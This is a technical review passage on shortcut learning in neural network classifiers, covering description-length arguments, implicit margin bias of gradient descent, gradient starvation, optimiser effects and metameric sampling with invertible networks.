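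These results show that the network favors simple features but also learns complex ones. When Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features, performance fell noticeably, although most of those features had little importance individually. The study covers only the features that one network learned, so it cannot show which features of the photographs that network ignored. The complexity score assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to read linearly as the layer can. If a layer does not, the score overstates the feature's complexity.

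### Paying for the model

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of its own description and the data encoded with it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a classifier and then transmits the labels in a code based on the classifier's probabilities. A label with probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the length of the whole message is the length of the classifier's description plus the classifier's total cross-entropy in bits.

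Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this two-part code to the choice between features. For a classifier $q$ that takes $L(q)$ bits to describe, the expected length of the message for $N$ training examples is

$$L(q) + N\,H(Y|X) + N\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|X)\,\|\,q(\cdot|X)\big)\right].$$

The middle term is the same for every classifier, so the choice depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model plus $N$ times the extra bits per label from using the classifier's probabilities instead of the true ones.

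Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a more complex feature takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 400 bits for the shortcut and 1,000 for the complex feature. With 10,000 examples, they are 3,100 and 1,000. The two are equal when the shortcut's waste has used up its initial advantage of 900 bits:

$$N = \frac{1000 - 100}{0.3} = 3000.$$

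A better shortcut postpones the switch. If it wastes only 0.003 bits per label, the complex feature becomes worthwhile after 300,000 examples.

If the shortcut wastes no bits on the labels, more data of the same kind never causes a switch away from it. In shiftMNIST, suppose that the pixel takes 100 bits to describe and the shape 1,000. A classifier that uses only the pixel takes 100 bits, one that uses only the shape takes 1,000, and one that uses both takes about 1,100, or somewhat less if the two detectors share parts. None of them wastes bits on the labels, so these totals are the same for ten examples or ten million. Cross-entropy alone is the same for all three classifiers, but once the bits needed to describe the model are counted, the pixel-only classifier is strictly best.

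Data of a different kind can change which feature the two-part code selects. Suppose the pixel is missing from 1% of the training images. The pixel classifier can only guess on those images, which adds 3.32 bits for each one, or 0.033 bits per label on average. After about 27,000 examples, using the shape gives a shorter total code. A classifier that used both features would still need up to 100 more bits than one that used only the shape, and it wouldn't encode the labels in fewer bits, so the two-part code switches from one single-feature classifier to another.

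With an ideal readout, feature $B$ is worth adding to feature $A$ once $N \times I(Y;B|A)$, the information $B$ adds about the labels of $N$ examples, exceeds the number of bits needed to describe $B$. If $A$ and $B$ each match the label 90% of the time with independent errors, $B$ saves 0.21 bits per label, so a 1,000-bit description is justified after about 4,700 examples. If $A$ instead matches the label 99.9% of the time, $B$ saves 0.0025 bits per label, and justifying the same description takes 400,000 examples. If $B$ adds little enough information, no realistic dataset is large enough to justify including it.

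The cross-entropy loss covers only the second half of this calculation, the bits saved on labels. It includes no penalty for the model itself. If trained networks behave as though there were one, it must come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser or an added regulariser. That would count against the claim that the loss is the main cause of narrow learning.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

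Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch between features at the dataset sizes that the two-part code predicts. Their images are handwritten digits from EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST, and the label indicates whether the digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are swapped. When they flip labels to add noise, the colour follows the flipped label.

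Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of $K$ random patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment but carries no information about the label by itself. Colour and environment together determine the label, in the same way as the two coins. To use them, a network must learn which environment each of the $2K$ patterns belongs to, so $K$ controls the complexity of the feature.

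The two main settings pit a simpler candidate against a more complex and more accurate one. The bits wasted per label follow from the accuracies:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of environments | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Flipped labels | none | 15% |
| Watermark | none | 50 patterns per environment |
| Simpler candidate | colour, right 75% of the time | digit shape, right 85% of the time |
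| More complex candidate | digit shape, always right | colour with watermark, always right |
| Bits wasted by the simpler candidate | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The theory predicts that networks in setting A will rely on colour until the training set is large enough to make extracting the shape worthwhile. In setting B, they should rely on shape first, then switch to the watermark as the training set grows. More data therefore makes the network more robust in setting A and less robust in setting B, because neither the colour rule nor the watermark is guaranteed to hold in a new environment.

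To make numerical predictions, Marty and colleagues estimated the number of bits needed to describe each candidate. They used prequential coding, which encodes each label with a model trained on the labels before it. They shuffled every feature except one, trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples, and recorded the loss on new examples. The estimate is the area between this learning curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to zero over the first 2,000 examples, the estimate is 1,000 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

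They then trained networks on images with all the features intact and measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling it across the test images. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature begins to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the old one. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Training used cross-entropy with slight weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights.

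Both predicted sequences appeared. In setting B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as the networks relied more on the watermark. Across variations of the two settings, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The switch came earlier when the colour was less reliable in setting A or the shape was less reliable in setting B, and later when the bank of watermarks was larger. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch point. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate models uses only one of the competing features.

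The high correlation is less independent evidence than it looks, because the predictions come from learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone, together with the feature's accuracy, predicts which feature it will rely on when both are present. This does not establish that training minimises description length in general.

Neither main setting has two features that each determine the label, as shiftMNIST does. Marty and colleagues observed that networks switch to shape later when colour is more reliable. The predicted preference for the easier to extract of two fully predictive features is the limit of that trend. The changeovers are gradual, though, so even at that limit a real network may rely partly on a feature that an ideal compressor would drop.

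### How closely networks resemble compressors

The area under a learning curve is a rough estimate of a model's code length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that this estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it need not be a bound on anything. They compared it with a stricter method that constructs an explicit code for the trained model, and found that the area was typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly. In the two-part code, tripling every model's code length would triple the predicted switch points without changing their correlation with the observed ones. The order in which networks take up features is therefore a safer prediction than the exact dataset size at which they take up each one.

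Finzi and colleagues also combine the two approaches by minimising description length over programs that must finish within a time limit. The limit matters because a short description can take a lot of computation to use. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule. All the rules are about equally short. The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54. A feature defined by rule 30 would therefore have a short definition but be of no use to these models.

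Whether networks compress well also depends on the code used. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks compress their training labels well under prequential coding, even with very many parameters. Two-part codes that transmit the trained network could not achieve this. The weights of a trained network can be a very long description of something the network learned from few examples.

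Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary objectives do not favour short descriptions of the weights. They started from small recurrent networks that solved language-like tasks perfectly, then searched for better ones under different objectives. One task was to predict strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. The perfect network took 139 bits to describe. When the objective was cross-entropy with only a cap on size, an evolutionary search replaced this network with a 430-bit one that encoded the training strings in 44 fewer bits but had a test loss 13% above the optimum. When the objective also penalised the length of the network's description, the search kept a 139-bit network.

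Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions on the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could apply it, with or without penalties on the size of the weights. They could not use gradient descent on the description-length objective because it isn't differentiable. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found for one such language that the correct solution was not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with common regularisers, but was an optimum of the description-length objective.

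These findings are compatible with the switches on coloured digits, because Abudy and colleagues counted the bits needed to write down the weights, while Marty and colleagues measured how quickly a network learned a feature. Only learning speed has support as a guide to which feature a network will use, and it depends on the network as well as the feature. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines the information that a model absorbs relative to its starting weights and training algorithm. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn later. If earlier training reduced the description length of the digit's shape below the pixel's 100 bits, the two-part code would favour the shape, even though the pixel still determined every label.

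## How gradient descent divides its effort among predictive features

The argument from mutual information concerns the minimum of the loss. When the input determines the label, training never reaches that minimum, because no finite scores bring the loss to zero. The features a network relies on when training stops depend on the path training took, which the argument does not cover.

Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a representation containing a feature that determines the label. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is already at its maximum, so all of the remaining loss is slack. If $m$ is the margin, the loss on one example is

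$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Raising a network's margin from 2 to 3 adds no information about the label, but it lowers the loss from 0.127 nats to 0.049. Training can raise the margin by putting more weight on the feature the network already uses or by adding weight to a redundant one, so even the weight on a redundant feature has a nonzero gradient.

The slope of the loss with respect to any weight $w$ is

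$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -\sigma(-m)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}, \qquad \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. This factor is the same for every weight, but the other factor, how much the margin rises per unit of weight, varies between weights. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so features that raise the margin more per unit of weight get more of the weight.

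### One dataset, two very different models

Suppose every training input has two coordinates, $x = (ay, by)$, where $y$ is the label. Each coordinate determines the label, so the two are fully redundant and differ only in size. A linear model with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ has the margin $a w_A + b w_B$, so the loss gradients for the two weights are in the ratio $a$ to $b$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps them in that ratio, and their contributions to the margin are in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the weaker feature supplies 20% of the margin.

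This division holds at every step, however small $\sigma(-m)$ becomes, because $\sigma(-m)$ multiplies both slopes. Any other loss that depends only on the margin, such as squared error, would give the same division.

If we instead write each weight as a square, $w = u^2$, and gradient descent adjusts $u$, the model can still compute any linear function with positive weights. But a weight that is already large now grows faster, because the slope with respect to $u$ contains an extra factor of $2u$. With small steps, each weight grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the size of its feature. The stronger feature has twice the rate, so while its weight grows by a factor of 10,000, the other grows by a factor of only 100.

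If both weights start at 0.0001, then $w_B$ is 0.01 when $w_A$ reaches 1. The margin is then $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.01 = 2.01$, and the weaker feature supplies about 0.5% of it. The plain linear model, trained on the same data, has the same loss at this margin but gets 20% of the margin from the weaker feature.

Neural networks resemble the squared version more than the plain one. Each hidden unit affects the output through the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so when one weight grows, the slope with respect to the other increases.

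### The preference for large margins

The linear model's 20% is an instance of a general result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. For the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy) and other losses with an exponential tail, they proved that the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent behave as

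$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that every margin is at least } 1,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The direction $\hat w$ is the max-margin solution: among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Neither the length nor the margin appears in the loss. The preference arises because examples with small margins dominate the gradient late in training. An example with a margin of 5 has a $\sigma(-m)$ about 150 times as large as one with a margin of 10.

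In the toy data, a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 gives a margin of 2 if it uses only the stronger feature and 2.24 if it divides the weights 2 to 1. Limiting Euclidean length therefore favors spreading the weight over redundant features. If the limit is on the sum of the weights instead, every unit moved to the weaker feature lowers the margin, so the best solution ignores that feature. The squared version moves towards this second solution. As $w_A$ grows from 1 to 4, the weaker feature's share falls from 0.5% to 0.25%.

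Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, analysed a variant of the squared model in which each weight is the difference of two squares and therefore starts at zero. They found that the starting size of the squares and the final training loss determine which kind of margin the model maximises. With large starting values, it behaves like the plain linear model for a long time and approaches the narrow solution only when the loss is extremely low.

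In their model, this can take a long time on the toy data. If the squares start at 1, the weaker feature supplies 19.5% of the margin when the margin is 2.5. It still supplies 12.5% when the loss has fallen to about $10^{-10}$, and 4.7% at $10^{-91}$. No one trains a network to such a loss, so a theorem about the limit can describe a real network poorly. Convergence is slow in the linear case too. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls as $1/t$ but the distance from the max-margin direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

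The loss affects which solution training approaches. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent need not approach the max-margin direction if the loss falls off too slowly at large margins. But cross-entropy isn't unusual in favoring a particular solution. As Soudry and colleagues note, gradient descent on squared error finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data when it starts from zero. In the toy example, that solution also divides the margin 80 to 20.

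Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, extended the max-margin result to networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If training converges in direction, it ends with the largest margin possible for a given value of the "variation norm", which adds up the sizes of the hidden units' contributions. Like the limit on the sum of the weights, this norm allows the network to concentrate on a few kinds of hidden unit. Training only the output layer instead maximizes the margin for a norm based on squares. Chizat and Bach assume that the hidden units initially point in every direction. They don't prove that training converges or estimate how long it would take.

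Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, used this result to prove an extreme case of narrow learning. In their data, the coordinates are independent once the label is known. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold and a wide enough gap. At least one other also separates them perfectly but needs more than one threshold, as when one class has values near −1 and +1 and the other near 0. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's output depends only on the single-threshold coordinate, however many others there are.

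In this special case, training fails to learn features that the loss does not require. A network that used several coordinates could reach an equally low loss, but the preference for a large margin, measured by the variation norm, rules it out.

### Gradient starvation

In the toy data, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ slowed both weights equally, because every example contained both features in the same proportions. It can favour one feature when the proportions vary between examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for such a case. In the paper's setup, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $r$ of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class.

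Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be a hidden unit's responses to the common and the rare feature, and let $z$ be its outgoing weight. Under cross-entropy they grow at the rates

$$\alpha' = r z\,\sigma(-z(\alpha+\beta)) + (1-r)\, z\,\sigma(-z\alpha), \qquad \beta' = r z\,\sigma(-z(\alpha+\beta)).$$

Only examples with the rare feature increase $\beta$, and all of them also contain the common feature. As $\alpha$ grows, the network classifies these examples more confidently, so $\sigma(-z(\alpha+\beta))$ shrinks and $\beta$ grows more slowly.

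Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $p$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that an input with only the rare feature then gets a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-r \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}.$$

If one example in ten has the rare feature and $p$ is 99%, the limit is 61%, hardly better than guessing. Raising $p$ to 99.99% increases the limit only to 72%.

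Rarity alone accounts for part of this handicap. With a linear loss, whose slope never shrinks, $\beta$ would grow exactly $r$ times as fast as $\alpha$. If training stopped at the same score for the common feature, the rare feature would reach exactly the limit in the theorem. Cross-entropy's shrinking gradient lowers the rare feature's probability further and makes the handicap persist, because later steps add less and less.

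In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to classify them. It classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is below chance. They concluded that the network had not learned the animals' other features. But the test measures whether the network relies on those features, not whether they can be decoded from its activations. It also can't distinguish the effect of a shrinking gradient from that of the head start a strong feature gets in the toy models.

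*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the idea a formal definition. It considers a linearised network, one so wide that its output remains nearly a linear function of its parameters $\theta$ during training. A matrix $\Phi_0$ contains the slope of each training output with respect to each parameter. With the labels on the diagonal of a matrix $\mathbf Y$, the singular value decomposition

$$\mathbf Y \Phi_0 = U S V^{\top}$$

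splits the network's behaviour into separate directions, which the paper calls features. They are mathematical components of the network's response to the dataset and need not match properties such as colour or shape. The number $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives its weight in each example. The response $z_j$ is the sum of the examples' margins under those weights.

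Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

where the star marks the value at the end of training. The paper's main theorem proves this inequality for a linearised network with two classes and two features, where feature 1 is stronger and a small overlap couples the features. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a squared weight-decay penalty. The derivation is approximate and assumes that the penalty is weak.

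Two training examples are enough to see the effect. Suppose their margins are

$$m_1 = 0.98\,z_1 - 0.2\,z_2, \qquad m_2 = 0.2\,z_1 + 0.98\,z_2,$$

so that example 2 depends mainly on feature 2 but gets some help from feature 1. Set the weight-decay coefficient to 0.01 and $s_2^2$ to 1, and find the minimum of the penalised loss for two strengths of feature 1:

| $s_1^2$ | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Margin of example 2 |
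|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 23 | 0.56 | 5.2 |

The network classifies example 2 more confidently in the second case, although its response to that example's main feature has fallen by more than three quarters. Using feature 1 now incurs so little weight decay penalty that the feature's small overlap with example 2 accounts for most of this confidence.

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It compares the endpoints of training for features of different strengths, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show that gradients diminish during training. It also requires weight decay, because plain cross-entropy has no finite optimum to compare when a network can separate the classes. Morwani and colleagues add that its conditions are hard to interpret. The theorem also relies on a linearised network,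 which cannot develop new features, although doing so is much of what a deep network does.

*Gradient Starvation* also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the network's scores, restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay and a different architecture did not.

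### When the perfect feature loses

In these examples, the neglected feature adds no information once the network has the dominant one. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* gives a case in which training makes the network rely more on the less informative feature. Each input has 300 coordinates. One equals the label, +1 or −1, in every example. Another is a shortcut that takes the values +10 and −10, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise.

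The perfect feature provides the full 1 bit of information about the label and the shortcut provides only 0.53 bits, so the information argument implies that a classifier will use the perfect feature and can ignore the shortcut.

A linear model trained on 1,000 examples relied partly on the shortcut, even though another feature predicted the label perfectly. It classified all the training examples correctly, and its loss fell to around $10^{-9}$. On new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut was correct and about 30% of those where the shortcut was wrong. A model that relied only on the perfect feature would have classified every new example correctly.

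Averaged over the training data, the shortcut's coordinate multiplied by the label is $10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 8$, compared with 1 for the perfect feature, so the shortcut's weight initially grows eight times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for networks with separate parts for the two features. The shortcut leads early in training if its strength, discounted for the examples in which it is wrong, exceeds the reliable feature's.

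An early lead may not last, because about 100 of the 1,000 training examples contradict the shortcut. The model fits these examples using the noise, which is different in each one and so can identify it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same sequence for classifiers in general. Once the shortcut fits most examples confidently, their loss flattens and leaves little gradient towards more reliable features, and the model then overfits the remaining examples.

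The max-margin result explains why this solution can survive to the end of training. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number that contradict the shortcut, $d$ the number of coordinates and $c$ the factor that enlarges the shortcut. The paper's Theorem 1 says that there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that, for large enough $n$, if

$$0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad c > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}},$$

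then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ the max-margin solution satisfies $c\,w_{\text{shortcut}} > w_{\text{perfect}}$. The shortcut thus contributes more to the score than the perfect feature does, and accuracy on new examples that contradict the shortcut is at most 50%.

This happens because using the shortcut and the noise together can take weights with a smaller squared length than using the perfect feature alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut is enlarged tenfold, and there are 10,000 noise coordinates. With the perfect feature alone, a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. A shortcut weight of about 0.12 has a squared length of 0.014 and gives the other 990 examples a margin of about 1.2, but it gives the 10 contradicting examples a margin of −1.2.

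The noise weights can correct the 10 examples if they are a small multiple of the sum of those examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each example matches its own noise in all 10,000 coordinates, so its margin rises quickly, while the effects on other examples mostly cancel. These noise weights have a squared length of about 0.006, which brings the total squared length to 0.02. This is one fiftieth of what the perfect feature requires, so a search for the shortest weights does not use the perfect feature.

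Having many coordinates helps this solution, but the model does not need more parameters than examples. A corollary extends the theorem to $d < n$, and the simulation had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples. The paper also reports similar results for neural networks and for training with a penalty on squared weights.

The information argument predicts the wrong solution because it describes the whole data distribution, while the model is trained on a sample. Noise carries no information about the label in the full distribution, but in the 1,000 training examples, the shortcut and the noise together determine every label, just as the perfect feature does. Either solution can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the preference for large margins determines which one the model learns. The paper proves that a linear model with fewer coordinates than examples would use only the perfect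 feature if it had to give every training example the same margin. This result motivates the paper's margin-control losses.

### How counterexamples change the outcome

A network that sees fresh examples at every step cannot memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a network, with one hidden layer and the logistic loss, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so extracting it from them requires nonlinear processing. The third value is a shortcut that disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

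If the exceptions are rare enough, the network provably still follows the shortcut after as many steps as it would need to learn the two-value rule on its own. As $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong.

Early in training, the responses to both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push and soon determines almost every prediction by itself. Examples that agree with the shortcut then have large positive margins, so their $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero and they contribute little gradient towards the rule. The exceptions have large negative margins and contribute strongly, but there are too few to compensate. This is gradient starvation in a network that can develop new features, and here the flattening of cross-entropy at large positive margins does cause the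 suppression of the rule.

The suppression can be temporary. In simulations with more frequent exceptions, the shortcut's influence grew and then declined, and several hidden units began to follow the two-value rule after about 500 steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network ended up with separate groups of units for the rule and the shortcut, and never fully dropped the shortcut.

They also derived how long the rule takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised single unit. The shortcut settles at a margin of $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, and the response to the rule then grows exponentially at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. The table applies this formula to a response that starts at 0.01, with the learning rate of 0.05 from their simulations.

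| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Information the rule adds to the shortcut (bits) | Steps until the rule overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | about 250 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 8,100 |

Here, both the information argument and the theory of training imply that the less information the neglected feature adds, the longer it takes to emerge. With no exceptions, as in shiftMNIST, the formula gives no time at which the rule takes over. The formula has not yet been proved for the full network, and it leaves out the rule's own effect on the margins until shortly before the crossing.

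### The same loss with a different optimiser

The division of effort also depends on the rule that turns slopes into steps. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the direction of its slope. It is a simplified form of Adam, a very common optimiser. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. On the toy data, with features of size 2 and 1, these rules give the following results at a margin of about 2:

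| Model | Optimiser | Margin supplied by the weaker feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | Coordinate descent | 0% |
| Squared weights, starting at 0.0001 | Gradient descent | 0.5% |
| Plain weights | Gradient descent | 20% |
| Plain or squared weights | Sign descent | 33% |

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a similar contrast between gradient descent and sign descent for a network with one hidden layer. One class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses the vertical position too. Gradient descent aligned every hidden unit with the horizontal axis and produced a straight boundary. Sign descent produced a bent boundary and, under some conditions on the clusters, a lower error on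 new data.

The vertical position is not redundant here, yet the network trained by gradient descent did not use it. The proofs also use a linear loss, whose slope stays the same however confident the network becomes. Narrow learning can therefore occur without full redundancy and without a loss that flattens as cross-entropy does. This is evidence against the loss being the main cause of narrow learning, though the theorems assume unlimited data and fixed output weights.

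Changing the optimiser does not reliably solve the problem. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better than ordinary gradient descent on several datasets with misleading features, but on the crescents in *Gradient Starvation*, Adam learned the same nearly straight boundary. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. In deep linear networks with squared error, gradient descent learns the components of the data one by one, strongest first, while an idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. The paper warns that this can remove a useful bias, since learning simple components first often helps a network learn the rest.

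The learning rate also affects which features a network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on images in which a harder feature determined the label and an easier one sometimes pointed to the wrong label. In their coloured digits, the colour was misleading in 2.5% of the training images. Higher learning rates made networks rely more on the harder feature. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes on the misleading images, where $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 and the gradient is therefore large.

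In the model from *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), computing each step from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while the random variation of small batches favours the reliable feature. The model makes the strong assumption that the network already has separate parts for the two features. Its loss is squared error, so the derived preference for shortcuts does not depend on cross-entropy.

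## Different images that produce identical outputs

The theory of training covers networks far simpler than those that classify photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues tested their claim on deep networks by looking for images that belong to different classes but produce the same logits. If a network does not use some class-relevant features, changing only those features could change an image's true class without changing the logits.

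In an invariance-based adversarial example, two inputs have the same activations at some layer, and therefore the same prediction, but an oracle, such as a human observer, assigns them to different classes. The network is not sensitive enough to the difference between them, whereas in an ordinary adversarial example it is too sensitive, and a change too small for people to notice alters its prediction.

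### A classifier that discards nothing

Most networks discard information about the image before the logits, which makes it hard to work backwards from logits to images. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by adapting the i-RevNet, an image classifier in which every step is reversible. Each block splits its activations in half and adds a function of one half to the other. Suppose the halves are 5 and 2, and the function turns 2 into 7. The result is 12 and 2. The 2 is unchanged, so one can compute the 7 again and subtract it from 12 to recover the 5, even if the function itself is not invertible.

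An invertible network has as many outputs as inputs. With $C$ classes, the first $C$ outputs, $z_s$, serve as the logits. The rest, $z_n$, are called nuisance outputs and have no effect on the prediction. A 784-pixel digit gives ten logits and 774 nuisance outputs. If $F$ is the whole network, the two sets together are enough to rebuild the image exactly:

$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n), \qquad x = F^{-1}(z_s, z_n).$$

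Metameric sampling combines the logits of one image, $x_1$, with the nuisance outputs of another, $x_2$, and inverts the network:

$$\tilde x = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. The new image has the same logits as $x_1$ by construction, so the network assigns both images the same class probabilities. The experiment tests whether the new image still looks like a member of $x_1$'s class.

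The simplest test used points in a high-dimensional space, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 10. A point's class is the sphere it lies on, so its distance from the centre gives the true answer without a human judge. Jacobsen and colleagues found paths from one sphere to the other along which the network's decision did not change. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance outputs, did not have this problem.

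On MNIST and ImageNet, the combined images looked like plausible digits and photographs, and they resembled the image that supplied the nuisance outputs. One could therefore replace nearly all of an image's visible content without changing its logits. The ImageNet network was a reasonably good classifier, whose first choice was wrong for 29.5% of photographs, compared with 24.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

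An ordinary ResNet has no exact inverse, so Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent on the pixels to make an image's logits approximately match those of an image from another class. This also worked, but the result is harder to interpret. If slightly adjusting a dog picture gives it the logits of a cat picture, the network is both too sensitive to the adjustment and too insensitive to the difference between the animals.

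On MNIST, the nuisance outputs, which the network did not use to classify images, identified the digit as well as the logits did. A separate classifier trained on the nuisance outputs had an error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits, a difference of 5 mistakes on 10,000 test digits.

The network contained the class information, but its prediction did not depend on it. Training did not necessarily put the information there, since an invertible network keeps it even with random weights, and removing ten numbers out of 784 would probably leave most digits identifiable.

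### How much a matching pair proves

Any continuous function that turns 784 numbers into ten must give some different inputs the same outputs. Even a perfect digit classifier would therefore give some different images identical logits, whatever loss it was trained with, so the important question is which images match.

Metameric sampling is more demanding than a search for any match, as two tiny invertible networks illustrate. As in the earlier toy networks, let pixel and shape both equal the label on every training image, and suppose that an image consists of nothing else. Network A uses the pixel as its score and ignores the shape. Network B uses the sum of the two and ignores the difference, pixel minus shape. Now combine the score of an image of class +1 with the ignored output of an image of class −1:

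| | Score | Ignored output | Rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | pixel +1, shape −1 |
| Network B | 2 | 0 | pixel +1, shape +1 |

Metameric sampling on Network B produces an ordinary image of class +1, because the network's ignored output is 0 on all training images and so carries no information about the label. Other inputs have the same score as this image, such as one with a pixel of 3 and a shape of −1, but metameric sampling never produces them. The MNIST network resembles Network A because its ignored outputs identify the digit.

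This also means that most of the combined images lie off the data distribution. They would follow it only if the logits and nuisance outputs were independent, but on MNIST each predicts the digit almost perfectly. On test images, the two classifiers can disagree only when at least one is wrong, which happens on at most 0.73% of them. When the logits come from one randomly chosen image and the nuisance outputs from another, the classifiers disagree about 90% of the time.

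These images therefore contain combinations of outputs that real digits almost never produce, however natural they look. The training loss averages only over real digits, so the network's handling of these combinations hardly affects it. This is consistent with the argument from mutual information. The matching experiments don't compare cross-entropy with another loss, so they aren't evidence that it is worse. Jacobsen and colleagues separately trained networks with their independence cross-entropy.

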